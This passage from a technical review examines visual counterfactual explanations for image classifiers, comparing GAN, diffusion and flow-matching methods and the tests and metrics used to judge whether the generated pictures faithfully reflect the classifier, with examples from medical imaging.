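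When the residents saw only the decision, in 23 responses they explained their understanding by saying that the decision was correct or that the system presumably reasoned as they did. One resident assumed that it simply compared the heart's width with the chest's. Experts can feel that they understand a classifier without any evidence of how it works, so their ratings of understanding may partly measure whether they agree with its decisions.

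Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual, which makes healthy X-rays look like pneumonia and vice versa, on people without medical training, who can't fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. They compared it with two kinds of heatmap, LIME and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation). LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that mattered most. LRP passes the prediction back through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it. GANterfactual's counterfactual images did significantly better than both heatmaps on all the measures reported: understanding of the system, satisfaction with the explanation, trust, emotions and confidence in one's own abilities.

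This advantage over heatmaps is clearer than the one among the residents, but the task probably contributed to it. Pneumonia usually shows up as cloudiness in the lungs, a change in texture that a heatmap can locate but not depict, and the researchers chose it partly for that reason. Heatmaps might do better on a condition that people could identify from its location alone. Greater trust is also a mixed result, because an explanation should raise trust in a classifier's correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

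## How can one tell whether a picture shows the classifier or the generator?

A counterfactual picture depends on the classifier, on the generator's prior and on the search that found it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that such pictures explain one black box with another. A little algebra shows why a single picture cannot separate the three. When a search moves the latent code a small step η along the classifier's gradient, the image changes by approximately

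$$\Delta x\approx \eta\,J_G J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_x f$$

The gradient comes from the classifier, and the factor J_G J_Gᵀ that multiplies it comes from the generator. Suppose an eye classifier's output rises by 1 for each step of redder tint and by 3 for each step of added exudates, while the generator changes tint at a speed of 4 and exudates at a speed of 0.5. The squared speeds are 16 and 0.25, so the picture gains 16 steps of tint for every 0.75 steps of exudates. A viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on tint, although it is three times as sensitive to exudates. A classifier equally sensitive to both would give 16 and 0.25, which looks almost the same.

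To find out what each part contributes, one has to change it and keep the others fixed. Wang and Ponce changed the generator by running two generators on the same neurons, but changing the classifier is usually easier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for heatmaps, replacing the classifier's weights with random ones to see whether the explanation changed. Some heatmap methods produced compelling pictures that hardly depended on the classifier. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the test to a method that edits a photograph towards a chosen class. With the trained classifier, the method changed a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards the intended bird. As more layers became random, the edits first drifted towards arbitrary targets and then stopped, as expected of a method that depends on the classifier.

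*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) included an untrained network in a test of seven ImageNet classifiers. The untrained network gave none of its edited pictures the target label, but other classifiers assigned 14 to 23% of them to the target class. The method used gradients from a second, more robust classifier to reduce noise, and those gradients were producing the target class. Without the second classifier, the share fell to 0 to 4%. The pictures still differed from the originals by an LPIPS distance of 0.22, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for the trained classifiers, so much of the visible change occurred whether or not the classifier had learned anything.

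### Features the generator cannot draw

A generator can leave out a feature that the classifier uses, as the StylEx team's ordinary generator left out exudates. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, developed two tests for such omissions. The first runs a segmentation network that distinguishes 336 object classes on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compares the area that each class covers. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. They also summarised the differences in one number by applying the FID formula to object areas instead of activations. For bedrooms, it was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

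The second test shows what is missing from a particular photograph. Inverting all the layers of a large generator is difficult, so Bau and colleagues inverted only the later ones, G_f, by searching for intermediate activations r from which those layers reproduce the photograph x:

$$r^*=\arg\min_r \ell\big(G_f(r),x\big)$$

G_f can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if G_f cannot reproduce a person, neither can the generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing entirely rather than blurred or distorted. Such omissions are hard to notice because the picture looks fine without the missing object.

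If a classifier relied on people, which the generator leaves out, a search could flip its label only by changing something else, and the resulting picture would point to the wrong feature. Segmentation can reveal such omissions only for objects the segmentation network can label, which probably don't include exudates. Comparing the classifier's scores for a photograph and for the generator's copy of it also reveals missing features that have no name.

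### Attributes that change along with the cue

The opposite error is to add something the classifier ignores. If most blond people in the training photographs are women, a generator asked for darker hair may also make the face more masculine. One can measure such side effects with the Label Variation Score by Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. They train a separate classifier o_l for each labelled attribute l and compare its predictions before and after the edit:

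$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big(o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\big)$$

Here x′ is the counterfactual and d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree. An edit that adds makeup may reasonably raise the score for lipstick, but the score for smiling should stay low. The score cannot detect changes in unlabelled attributes.

A high score shows that an attribute changed, but not whether the classifier responded to it. Testing that requires changing the attribute alone. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, which moves an image along one direction at a time in the feature space of a large pretrained network and draws the result with a diffusion model. An edit counts as a "verified flip" only if the classifier's label changes and the chosen feature has moved the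 intended way when the new picture is passed back through the pretrained network.

They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The most active feature in its photographs was "trains", which explained nothing about the decision. Ranking features by verified flips identified rail tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti. Retraining with edited tracks raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% across groups of images that balanced car type and tracks, so the classifier had been using the tracks. A verified flip still doesn't guarantee that the other features stayed the same. Combining it with the Label Variation Score would check the labelled ones.

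### Adversarial changes beneath a plausible edit

A generator trained to change a classifier's label while staying close to the original image can learn to do so with imperceptible noise. This happened in *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025), where a network trained with an ordinary closeness loss learned to return the source image with such noise added. GANterfactual and StylEx run the same risk.

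To detect the noise, Chowdhury and colleagues blur the counterfactual slightly and check whether it keeps its new label. On handwritten digits, two methods that use generators, ExpGAN and C3LT, flipped every label, but after blurring only 61% of ExpGAN's pictures and 79% of C3LT's kept the target label. The test failed on microscope images of blood cells, where 99% of pictures from a standard adversarial attack, which lays noise over the image, kept the target label. Blurring could also erase a fine but real cue, such as hair on skin, so the test can err in both directions.

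A second test is to run the edited pictures through other classifiers, since adversarial noise tends to work only on the network it was made for. Väth and colleagues did this with five trained classifiers. When the classifier under study was one of the four non-robust ones, it gave the target label to 90 to 99% of the pictures, but any other classifier agreed on only 28 to 64%. When it was the robust one, agreement was 66 to 76%. Väth and colleagues argue that the low agreement shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that most of these classifiers rely on features that don't really determine the class.

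That reading may be right for some pictures, but the test doesn't show which ones. DeepDerm responded to pink tint and Scanoma responded in the opposite way, so a faithful picture of DeepDerm's dependence on tint would fail a vote among classifiers just as noise would. A better check is to use a copy of the same classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) trains a new network, with different starting weights, to imitate the original's outputs. The copy should share the original's shortcuts but not the quirks that come from its particular weights. On a smile classifier, a diffusion method called DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those pictures also flipped the copy's label.

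In the same study, Bender and colleagues tested their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), with and without its generative model. Without it, the share of flips that carried over to the copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, so the generator does help. But using a generator is not enough, since a classifier's output can also have small irregularities among realistic images. SCE therefore searches with the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier.

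### Pictures between classes

A search may also flip the label on an unrealistic image in the gap between two classes. The results depend heavily on the target class. When Väth and colleagues replaced sensible targets, such as leopard for a cheetah, with distant ones, such as guacamole, the flip rate for one classifier fell from 95% to 72%, and the share that another classifier confirmed fell from 54% to 23%. They question whether counterfactuals between distant classes make sense.

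One can test a single picture with autoencoders. A measure called IM1 uses one autoencoder trained on the original class p and another trained on the target class q:

$$\text{IM1}(x')=\frac{\|x'-AE_q(x')\|^2}{\|x'-AE_p(x')\|^2+\epsilon}$$

An IM1 value below 1 means that the picture fits the target class better, but the ratio doesn't show how large the two errors are. It is about 1 whether both errors are 5 or both are 0.1. In the first case the picture belongs to neither class, while in the second it could pass for either, like an ambiguous handwritten digit. Hvilshøj and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier work to report the two errors separately, which would distinguish these cases. The test works best on simple images. On celebrity portraits, IM1 was between 0.98 and 1.03 for three very different methods.

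### How the usual measures can mislead

Researchers normally rate counterfactuals by flip rate, closeness to the original, realism, diversity and the number of attributes changed. An unfaithful method can do well on all of these.

The flip rate measures only success, and an adversarial attack can reach 100%. Closeness favours attacks even more, because they change so little. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods and also reported an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier labels in the same way as the first:

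| | Digits: distance | Digits: FID | Digits: oracle | Portraits: distance | Portraits: FID | Portraits: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over pixels | 16 | 50 | 73% | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Gradient search guided by an autoencoder | 43 | 308 | 38% | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Invertible generative network | 99 | 91 | 93% | 684 | 98 | 90% |

Pixel search stays much closer to the original pictures than the other methods do on both datasets, although its changes look like adversarial noise. It also has the best FID on digits, even though people find its pictures hard to recognise as the target class. FID gives a more sensible ranking on portraits. The generative network served as its own classifier, so the comparison reflects differences between the classifiers as well as between the methods. Hvilshøj and colleagues used it to study the measures rather than to rank the methods.

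Another weakness of FID is that it compares whole sets of images, so a generator that ignored its input and drew a random realistic member of the target class would score very well. Leaving the images unchanged also gives a good score. In the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, a method called REVISE had the best FID on digits, 1.96, but only 2% of its pictures received the target label.

Bender and colleagues measure diversity by making two counterfactuals for each image and recording how the attributes change in each. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of changes. If two adversarial images each shift the attributes slightly and at random, the lists are almost perpendicular and the score is close to 1.

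Their sparsity score compares the average attribute change with the largest:

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}$$

The average leaves out the largest change. If one attribute shifts by 0.01 and the others by 0, the score is a perfect 1, even though nobody could see the change. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a measure, COUT, that rewards changes that flip the label and affect few pixels, but a small adversarial patch would do both. Counting changed attributes has the same problem, since noise may not change any.

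Even a faithful counterfactual with good scores may be useless. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* that changing a smile classifier's output by adding a smile tells its developers nothing new. Their method, DiVE, measures how strongly each latent dimension influences the classifier, keeps the most influential ones fixed, and searches the rest for less obvious attributes, such as hair colour. This is a sensible way to look for biases, but because it excludes the most important cues, it cannot show how much the classifier depends overall on the ones it finds.

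### Planted biases

The most convincing tests use classifiers whose shortcut is known because the researchers put it there. In FakeMNIST, a dataset that Hvilshøj and colleagues used, handwritten digits have random labels, and coloured pixels in the top-left corner indicate the label. A faithful counterfactual therefore changes only those pixels. The generative network did this almost perfectly, while both gradient searches also altered the digits.

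Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts in more realistic settings. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of a portrait tended to accompany a smile. In another, called Square, the brightness of the background matched that of a small square whose brightness determined the label. The third used tissue samples in which tumours came from one hospital and healthy tissue from another. A simulated user who knows the right answers looks at the counterfactuals and proposes new training data, and the researchers retrain the classifier on it. They then test it on data without the shortcut and calculate the gain:

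$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the error halves and the gain is 50%. An adversarial picture should give no gain, because it doesn't show the classifier any meaningful change. The results in per cent were:

| Method | Tag: flip rate | Tag: gain | Square: flip rate | Square: gain | Hospital: flip rate | Hospital: gain |
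|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 93.0 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 8.3 | 24.0 | −3.3 | 77.5 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 53.0 | 22.0 |

On the hospital data, DiME had the highest flip rate but made the classifier worse, while SCE had the lowest flip rate and the highest gain. On Square, ACE's few successes had a sparsity score of 99.5% and all of them also worked on the copied classifier, but the gain was zero.

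The gain also depends on the set-up. In the 2026 study that introduced DiDAE, Bender and colleagues tested these methods on Square again. DiME now gained 69.1% and FastDiME 66.3%, while ACE averaged 38.8% with an equally large standard deviation across four runs. The hospital results barely changed. Bender and colleagues still trust the gain more than the other measures, because a pattern that fools the classifier, its copy and the oracle would score well on all the others. On a hair-colour classifier, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over, but many of its pictures contained masks and textures that no longer looked like a face. SCE gained 23.4% there and DiDAE 35.5%.

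Any extra training images might improve a classifier a little, so it helps to compare counterfactuals with ordinary ways of adding data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this for classifiers trained on X-rays whose view was linked to fluid around the lungs. Under the strongest link, switching the view changed the prediction at a rate of 0.593. Adding counterfactuals with the view switched to the training data reduced the rate to 0.115. Neither duplicating rare combinations nor cropping and rotating the images kept the classifiers' reliance on the view low at every strength of the link.

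Planted shortcuts are strong and easy to define, and the generator has usually seen them in its training data, so a method that finds a copyright tag may still miss a faint cue that no one planted. Measuring the gain also requires test data without the shortcut and someone who knows the right labels. The gain reflects a whole set of pictures, so it can't show whether a particular one is faithful.

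### What changes the output and what changes the truth

The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this research. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) separates the smallest change that alters a classifier's prediction, which is what Wachter and colleagues meant, from the causal sense due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's sense, the distribution

$$P(X_{A=a}\mid A=a',X=x')$$

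describes what the image x′, whose attribute A has the value a′, would have looked like if A had been a. The classifier doesn't appear in it.

Answering Pearl's question requires a causal model, which specifies which attributes influence which. A picture of a person thirty years older should probably show grey hair, but a picture of them with their hair dyed grey should not make them look older. A GAN trained on portraits learns only that age and grey hair occur together. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) therefore argues that a generator without a causal model misses the effects of an intervention, and that explanations based on observed data alone cannot reliably measure a feature's effect. The chest X-ray study uses a causal model. According to the study, such models need strong assumptions, one of which real data probably violate. Its pictures can still be useful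 in practice.

The reply is that auditing a classifier doesn't require hair colour and age to vary separately in real people. One can run a classifier on any picture, including one of a young person with grey hair. To find out whether it uses hair colour, one changes the hair, keeps the rest of the image fixed and reads the output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* goes further and treats unrealistic results as informative. If a small change unrelated to any disease makes a classifier output "diseased", this is the kind of flaw an audit should expose.

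This reply is convincing if the question is what the classifier responds to. A causal model is needed to tell whether a response is justified, for instance whether pale eyelid margins are a sign of diabetes. The method of He and Gori, which compares two sets of images without a classifier, answers neither question. Its edits show how the sets differ, and if the patients' scans came from a different machine, the differences would include traces of that machine.

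### Counterfactuals without a generator

If only the classifier matters, one can try to leave out the generator. The method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* needs no additional trained model and gives the same result every time:

1. For each training image that the classifier labels diseased, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce this label when a mask covers everything else. A stricter version also requires that masking these pixels removes the label.
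2. Given an image labelled healthy, find the most similar diseased one and list the brightness values in its set of pixels.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image and move each pixel under it step by step towards the values in the list.
4. Stop when the label changes. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

The researchers compared this method with GANterfactual and a diffusion method on classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions, using 560 and 277 images labelled healthy. The stricter version changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and of 67% of the skin images within 0.48. GANterfactual changed the label of most images but altered them heavily. Pixel by pixel, all its brain counterfactuals were further from their originals than 99% of pairs of different scans are from each other. They were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests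 that the GAN had learned to turn every scan into much the same picture. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion method changed the label of more skin images than the new method did. The generators were at a disadvantage because they had few images to learn from, with only 1,250 for skin.

The pictures are less realistic because the edits are altered patches, although an optional step smooths the patches to hide their straight edges. The list in the second step also discards the arrangement of the pixels, so the method can show that a brighter patch flips the label but not that an irregular border does. The search procedure still influences the pictures, because it determines the shape and position of the patch. Whether clinicians find the pictures useful has not yet been tested.

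Chowdhury and colleagues keep a network that draws pictures but remove the search. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the space of the classifier's penultimate activations h:

$$h_k=h-2k\,\frac{w\cdot h+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

where w is the target class's weights minus the original class's, and b is the same difference for the constants. Suppose that the target logit is 3 below the original one. At k = 0.5 the two are equal, and at k = 1, the mirror image, the target is 3 above. This path follows from the classifier's own weights, so neither the generator's prior nor an accident of the search can affect it.

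To turn h_k into a picture, however, Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder for each classifier, partly against a discriminator, and the decoder has its own prior. Its pictures were blurry for larger images, apparently because the classifier's activations had not kept the fine detail. They therefore added connections that copy detail from the original photograph, along with a heatmap that limits where the picture may change. The mirror images were more realistic than C3LT's on digits, with an FID of 3.2 compared with 9.0, but less realistic on blood cells, with 133 compared with 96. Pictures from just past the boundary were closer to the originals, but several looked adversarial, and recognisable changes appeared only further along the path.

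## Do diffusion and flow models produce better counterfactuals?

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly replaced the GAN in counterfactual methods with a diffusion model, and more recently with a flow-matching model. These generators produce a wider range of images, and many of the methods can start from a photograph without inverting it into a short code. But most of the methods take longer per image, and the generators have no compact space like StyleGAN's in which researchers can test every channel.

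### How the two models generate images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, one mixes a photograph x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The constant ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network receives x_t and t and estimates the noise. Generating an image starts from pure noise and takes many steps, each of which subtracts part of the estimated noise and usually adds a little fresh noise. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image, which is 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, while a StyleGAN code has 512. Some diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, but a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four channels, for example, still has 16,384 numbers.

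A flow-matching model learns to move points from one distribution to another. One takes a starting point a and an image b, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and trains a network v to predict the velocity that leads from a to b in a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,a+t\,b,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-(b-a)\big\|^2$$

If a pixel has the value 0.2 in the starting point a and 0.8 in the endpoint b, its velocity is 0.6, and each of 40 equal steps raises it by 0.015. Lines between different pairs can cross, so the network learns the average velocity at each point, and its paths may bend. Once the starting point is fixed, nothing else is random. The starting point can be noise or another image, but it must have as many numbers as the result because the model adds the velocity to it directly.

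### Steering the noise removal with a classifier

To make a counterfactual with a diffusion model, one adds noise to a photograph up to some intermediate step and then removes it again under the influence of the classifier. The coarse structure of the photograph survives the noise, so the result still resembles it. At each step the classifier shifts the mean μ of the next, less noisy image:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}L,\;\Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

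Σ is the variance the model assigns to the step. The loss L is small when the classifier gives the target label and the image stays close to the original.

An ordinary classifier is hard to use for steering a diffusion model because it was not trained on noisy images. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) proposed DiME, a method that avoids this problem. At every step, DiME runs the noise removal through to the end, applies the classifier to the resulting clean image, and uses that gradient to steer the noisy one. In their test on portraits, DiME flipped 97.9% of the labels, compared with 19.7% when the classifier was applied directly to the noisy images and 8.6% when the noise was removed without any classifier.

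DiME starts 60 steps from the end, so it needs about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion network for one picture. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), shortens this by estimating the clean image in a single step:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise.

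Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used the same estimate in their method, DVCE, and applied the method to classifiers of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They noted that nobody had shown that StylEx works with so many classes. With an ordinary classifier, their edits were barely visible and resembled adversarial examples. They therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients produce visible changes. They projected its gradient onto a cone of directions within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study.

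When the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the projected direction has components of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 along the studied classifier's gradient and sin 30° = 0.5 along a perpendicular direction that comes from the helper. If the studied classifier's gradient looks like noise, much of what a person sees may therefore come from the helper. This fits the result of Väth and colleagues, who used an untrained network and still got pictures that other classifiers assigned to the target class.

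ACE, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, needs no helper. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the photograph but passes the image through the diffusion model before the classifier sees it:

1. Add a little noise to the current image, for instance 5 steps out of 50, and remove it again. This erases fine adversarial patterns.
2. Give the restored image to the classifier, and adjust the unrestored one to bring the output closer to the target label. Repeat this up to 50 times.
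3. Mark the regions that changed most, and redraw the picture so that everything outside them matches the original.

The last step matters because noise removal can alter a person's hair when the target is only a smile.

### Early comparisons with GANs

The usual test in these years was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, at 128 by 128 pixels. The table compares the two diffusion methods with two GAN-based ones, Progressive Exaggeration and STEEX. STEEX's generator uses a separate code for each region of a face. "Same person" is again the share matched by face recognition.

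| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: same person | Age: FID | Age: same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration (GAN) | 35.8 | 85.3% | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| STEEX (GAN) | 10.2 | 96.9% | 11.8 | 97.5% |
| DiME (diffusion) | 3.17 | 98.3% | 4.15 | 95.3% |
| ACE (diffusion) | 1.27 | 99.9% | 1.45 | 99.6% |

The GANs' figures come from older papers. Jeanneret and colleagues say DiME leads partly because it never compresses the photograph into a short code, which would discard unusual details.

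That advantage also makes the scores look better than they should, because small edits improve FID when the edited photographs are compared with their originals. In their second paper, Jeanneret and colleagues therefore measured FID against a separate half of the dataset. On smiles, ACE scored 3.97 and DiME 4.89, a smaller gap than the 1.27 and 3.17 measured against the originals. They give no such figures for the GANs, and neither comparison includes StylEx.

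These scores also do not measure faithfulness. In tests by Bender and colleagues, few of the DiME images that changed the original classifier's decision also changed that of a copied classifier. Diffusion models clearly improved the pictures, but the early comparisons do not show whether they improved the explanations.

### Diffusion counterfactuals of the retina

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested with experts how realistic counterfactuals look. They argue that retinal images edited with GANs often have implausible blood vessels or the wrong colours, probably because the latent space mixes patient attributes with camera type and lighting. They also criticise StyleGAN counterfactuals for showing signs of disease before the classifier's decision changes. That seems a weak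 objection, since a classifier's score can rise well before the label flips.

A diffusion model was trained on about 49,500 photographs of the retina, with the diseased ones oversampled, and steered with DVCE's cone projection. The classifier detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, with 92.4% accuracy, and the robust helper classifier reached 90.0%.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time and had to pick the generated one. They identified the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists identified images from an earlier method, which uses a robust classifier and no generator, 90.4% of the time.

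In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated images as healthy or diseased. They correctly graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The team had chosen generated images that more than five participants had already taken for real, so the sample was not random. With so few images, the test could also have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

The method worked less well on severe disease. When the team generated pictures of the two most advanced stages, they showed only a few scattered haemorrhages, and the classifier gave the target stage a probability below 0.25. The training photographs contained few such cases, so a diffusion model can also leave out features that are rare in its training data.

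Ophthalmologists recognised the generated images more easily among OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina, and picked out 66.7% of those meant to look healthy. The edits often filled in the damage with the right texture but left the retina at its diseased thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness, in which case the unconvincing image would accurately show what the classifier had learned. They also suspect the generator, and the image alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

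They did not compare their method with StylEx, although the StylEx team had also studied retinas, because they found too little published code and detail to reproduce it.

### Flow matching as a replacement for the search

*LeapFactual* addresses three weaknesses at once. Gradient searches stall when the classifier is very confident. Generators trained on the classifier's output, such as StylEx's, have no continuous path between classes, according to the paper. Finally, counterfactuals usually stop just past the classifier's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. *LeapFactual* keeps a pretrained generator and trains a flow in its latent space, between a Gaussian distribution and the codes of each class. An explanation then works as follows:

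1. Find the picture's code and the classifier's label for it.
2. Run the flow backwards under that label, which removes information about the class. The paper calls this lifting.
3. Run the flow forwards under the target label, which puts the new class's information in. This is landing.
4. Repeat both with small steps until the classifier's label changes.

The search uses only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, so a person could take the classifier's place. An optional last stage makes the landing slightly longer than the lifting, which pushes the picture deeper into the target class.

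On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's counterfactuals received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search over codes and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the classifier. LeapFactual also changed the digits' area, slant and thickness less than either of the other methods.

An experiment on photographs of ten types of galaxy tested the optional stage. A classifier trained on a fifth of the photographs had an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to its training data lowered this to 79.7%, and adding the pushed ones raised it to 82.4%. The pushed pictures thus resemble the target class more closely. However, the ordinary ones may be better evidence for explaining the classifier. If the classifier calls a picture a round galaxy and an astronomer would not, the picture shows an error in the classifier that the extra push would hide.

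The largest experiment used a GAN. The researchers drew 20,000 portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from StyleGAN3, trained the flow on their codes in W, and used the network CLIP in place of a human judge of smiles. After 20 repetitions, 99.3% of the faces had the target label, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for randomly paired faces. The GAN's compact code was an advantage here because a flow over a diffusion model's much larger space would take considerably more computation to train.

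Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, do without a latent space. Their flow starts at the image itself and ends at an image of the target class, and a single network handles every pair of classes. For training, they match each image with the most similar one of the target class in the same batch, and add a loss that rewards the classifier's target label. They claim to remove both the reconstruction errors of encoders and the slow repeated guidance of diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, with images of 32 by 32 pixels, they compared it with C3LT, which combines a GAN with an autoencoder, and with FastDiME:

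| | Target label reached | FID to target class | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT (GAN) | 99.0% | 115.0 | 481 million |
| FastDiME (diffusion) | 16% | – | 53 million |
| CounterFlow (flow) | 100% | 62.5 | 39 million |

CounterFlow needs less than half as much computation per picture as C3LT and about 1/900 as much as FastDiME. FastDiME's 16% flip rate may be a poor guide to diffusion in general, since its flip rates in the tests by Bender and colleagues were higher and varied widely. The computation per picture leaves out training, which takes 400,000 steps and uses the classifier's labels, so a new classifier would normally need a new flow.

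Two further results make CounterFlow less convincing as an explanation. Sevellec and colleagues weakened the classifier by skipping an input preprocessing step, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. The method still reached every target label, and the FID to the target class moved only from 62.5 to 64.0. They present this as a strength, because the method works with any classifier. But FID cannot show whether individual pictures changed along with the classifier. Comparing the pictures generated from the same photograph for each classifier would show this.

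They also observe that the label usually flips early on the path, and that the remaining steps make the image more typical of its new class. The final image therefore contains changes that weren't needed to flip the label. Stopping at the flip would show more faithfully what changed the classifier's output, though the image might look less realistic.

### Do diffusion models have meaningful directions?

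*LatentGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that diffusion models lack clearly defined semantic axes, unlike GANs, where one direction can stand for age or expression. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) reaches a similar view by examining each part of a diffusion model that people call its latent space. The starting noise mostly affects the composition, and a modest change to it can produce a completely different picture. The encoded text prompt affects the content, but the model generated the interior of a room from the point halfway between a prompt for a dog and one for an astronomer on a horse.

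The noise does have some structure. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determinism of Randomness* that most small changes to the noise barely affect the image's meaning, while changes in a few directions affect it a lot. Wang and Ponce found the same unevenness in GANs. However, the sensitive directions in the noise depend on the starting point, and they may not correspond to named attributes.

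Usable directions do exist inside the network. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid of activations and enlarges it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named the activations at the narrowest point the h-space. They trained small networks to find shifts in these activations that match a text description, such as a smile. The same shift had much the same effect on different photographs, a larger shift had a stronger effect, and adding two shifts together combined their effects. They had to apply the shift to only one part of each denoising step, because applying it to both parts would nearly cancel its effect.

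The two views are compatible. The h-space has semantic directions, but it doesn't determine the picture as a GAN's code does. Schaerf points out that it is a grid of vectors, that its values change at every denoising step, and that other connections carry information around it. When Schaerf swapped activations between two images layer by layer, different layers controlled the structure, content and surface details, and their roles varied between models. A researcher could shift the h-space activations along an "age" direction and record a classifier's output, but each reading would require a full denoising run.

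### What still favours GANs

Diffusion models cover more of the variety in their training data than GANs do. Jeanneret and colleagues cite evidence that they reach higher recall at a similar FID. Starting from a partly noised photograph also preserves much that GAN inversion would lose, although DiME still distorted pendants and hands. A diffusion model is usually the better choice for varied photographs or for single images with unusual details.

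The deciding factor in an exhaustive search is the time needed per image. AttFind's 3.6 million chest X-ray images took 12 hours. The retinal diffusion method takes 1.14 minutes per image on one graphics processor, so the same number would take almost eight years. Removing noise without guidance is faster, and some newer models need only a few steps, but these models would still have no fixed list of channels to test.

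Changing one attribute at a time is also harder with diffusion, so some methods limit where the image may change. *MaskDiME* (2026) confines the edit to the 5% of the image that matters most for a smile, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses a heatmap method to select the region. But a mask cannot separate attributes that occupy the same place. A mask over glasses also covers the wrinkles behind them, so the edit can change both.

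*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts into the U-Net, which users can switch on and off. This gives direct control over single attributes, but someone has to choose and label the concepts in advance. The method also explains only the classifier built into the generator, not one already in use elsewhere.

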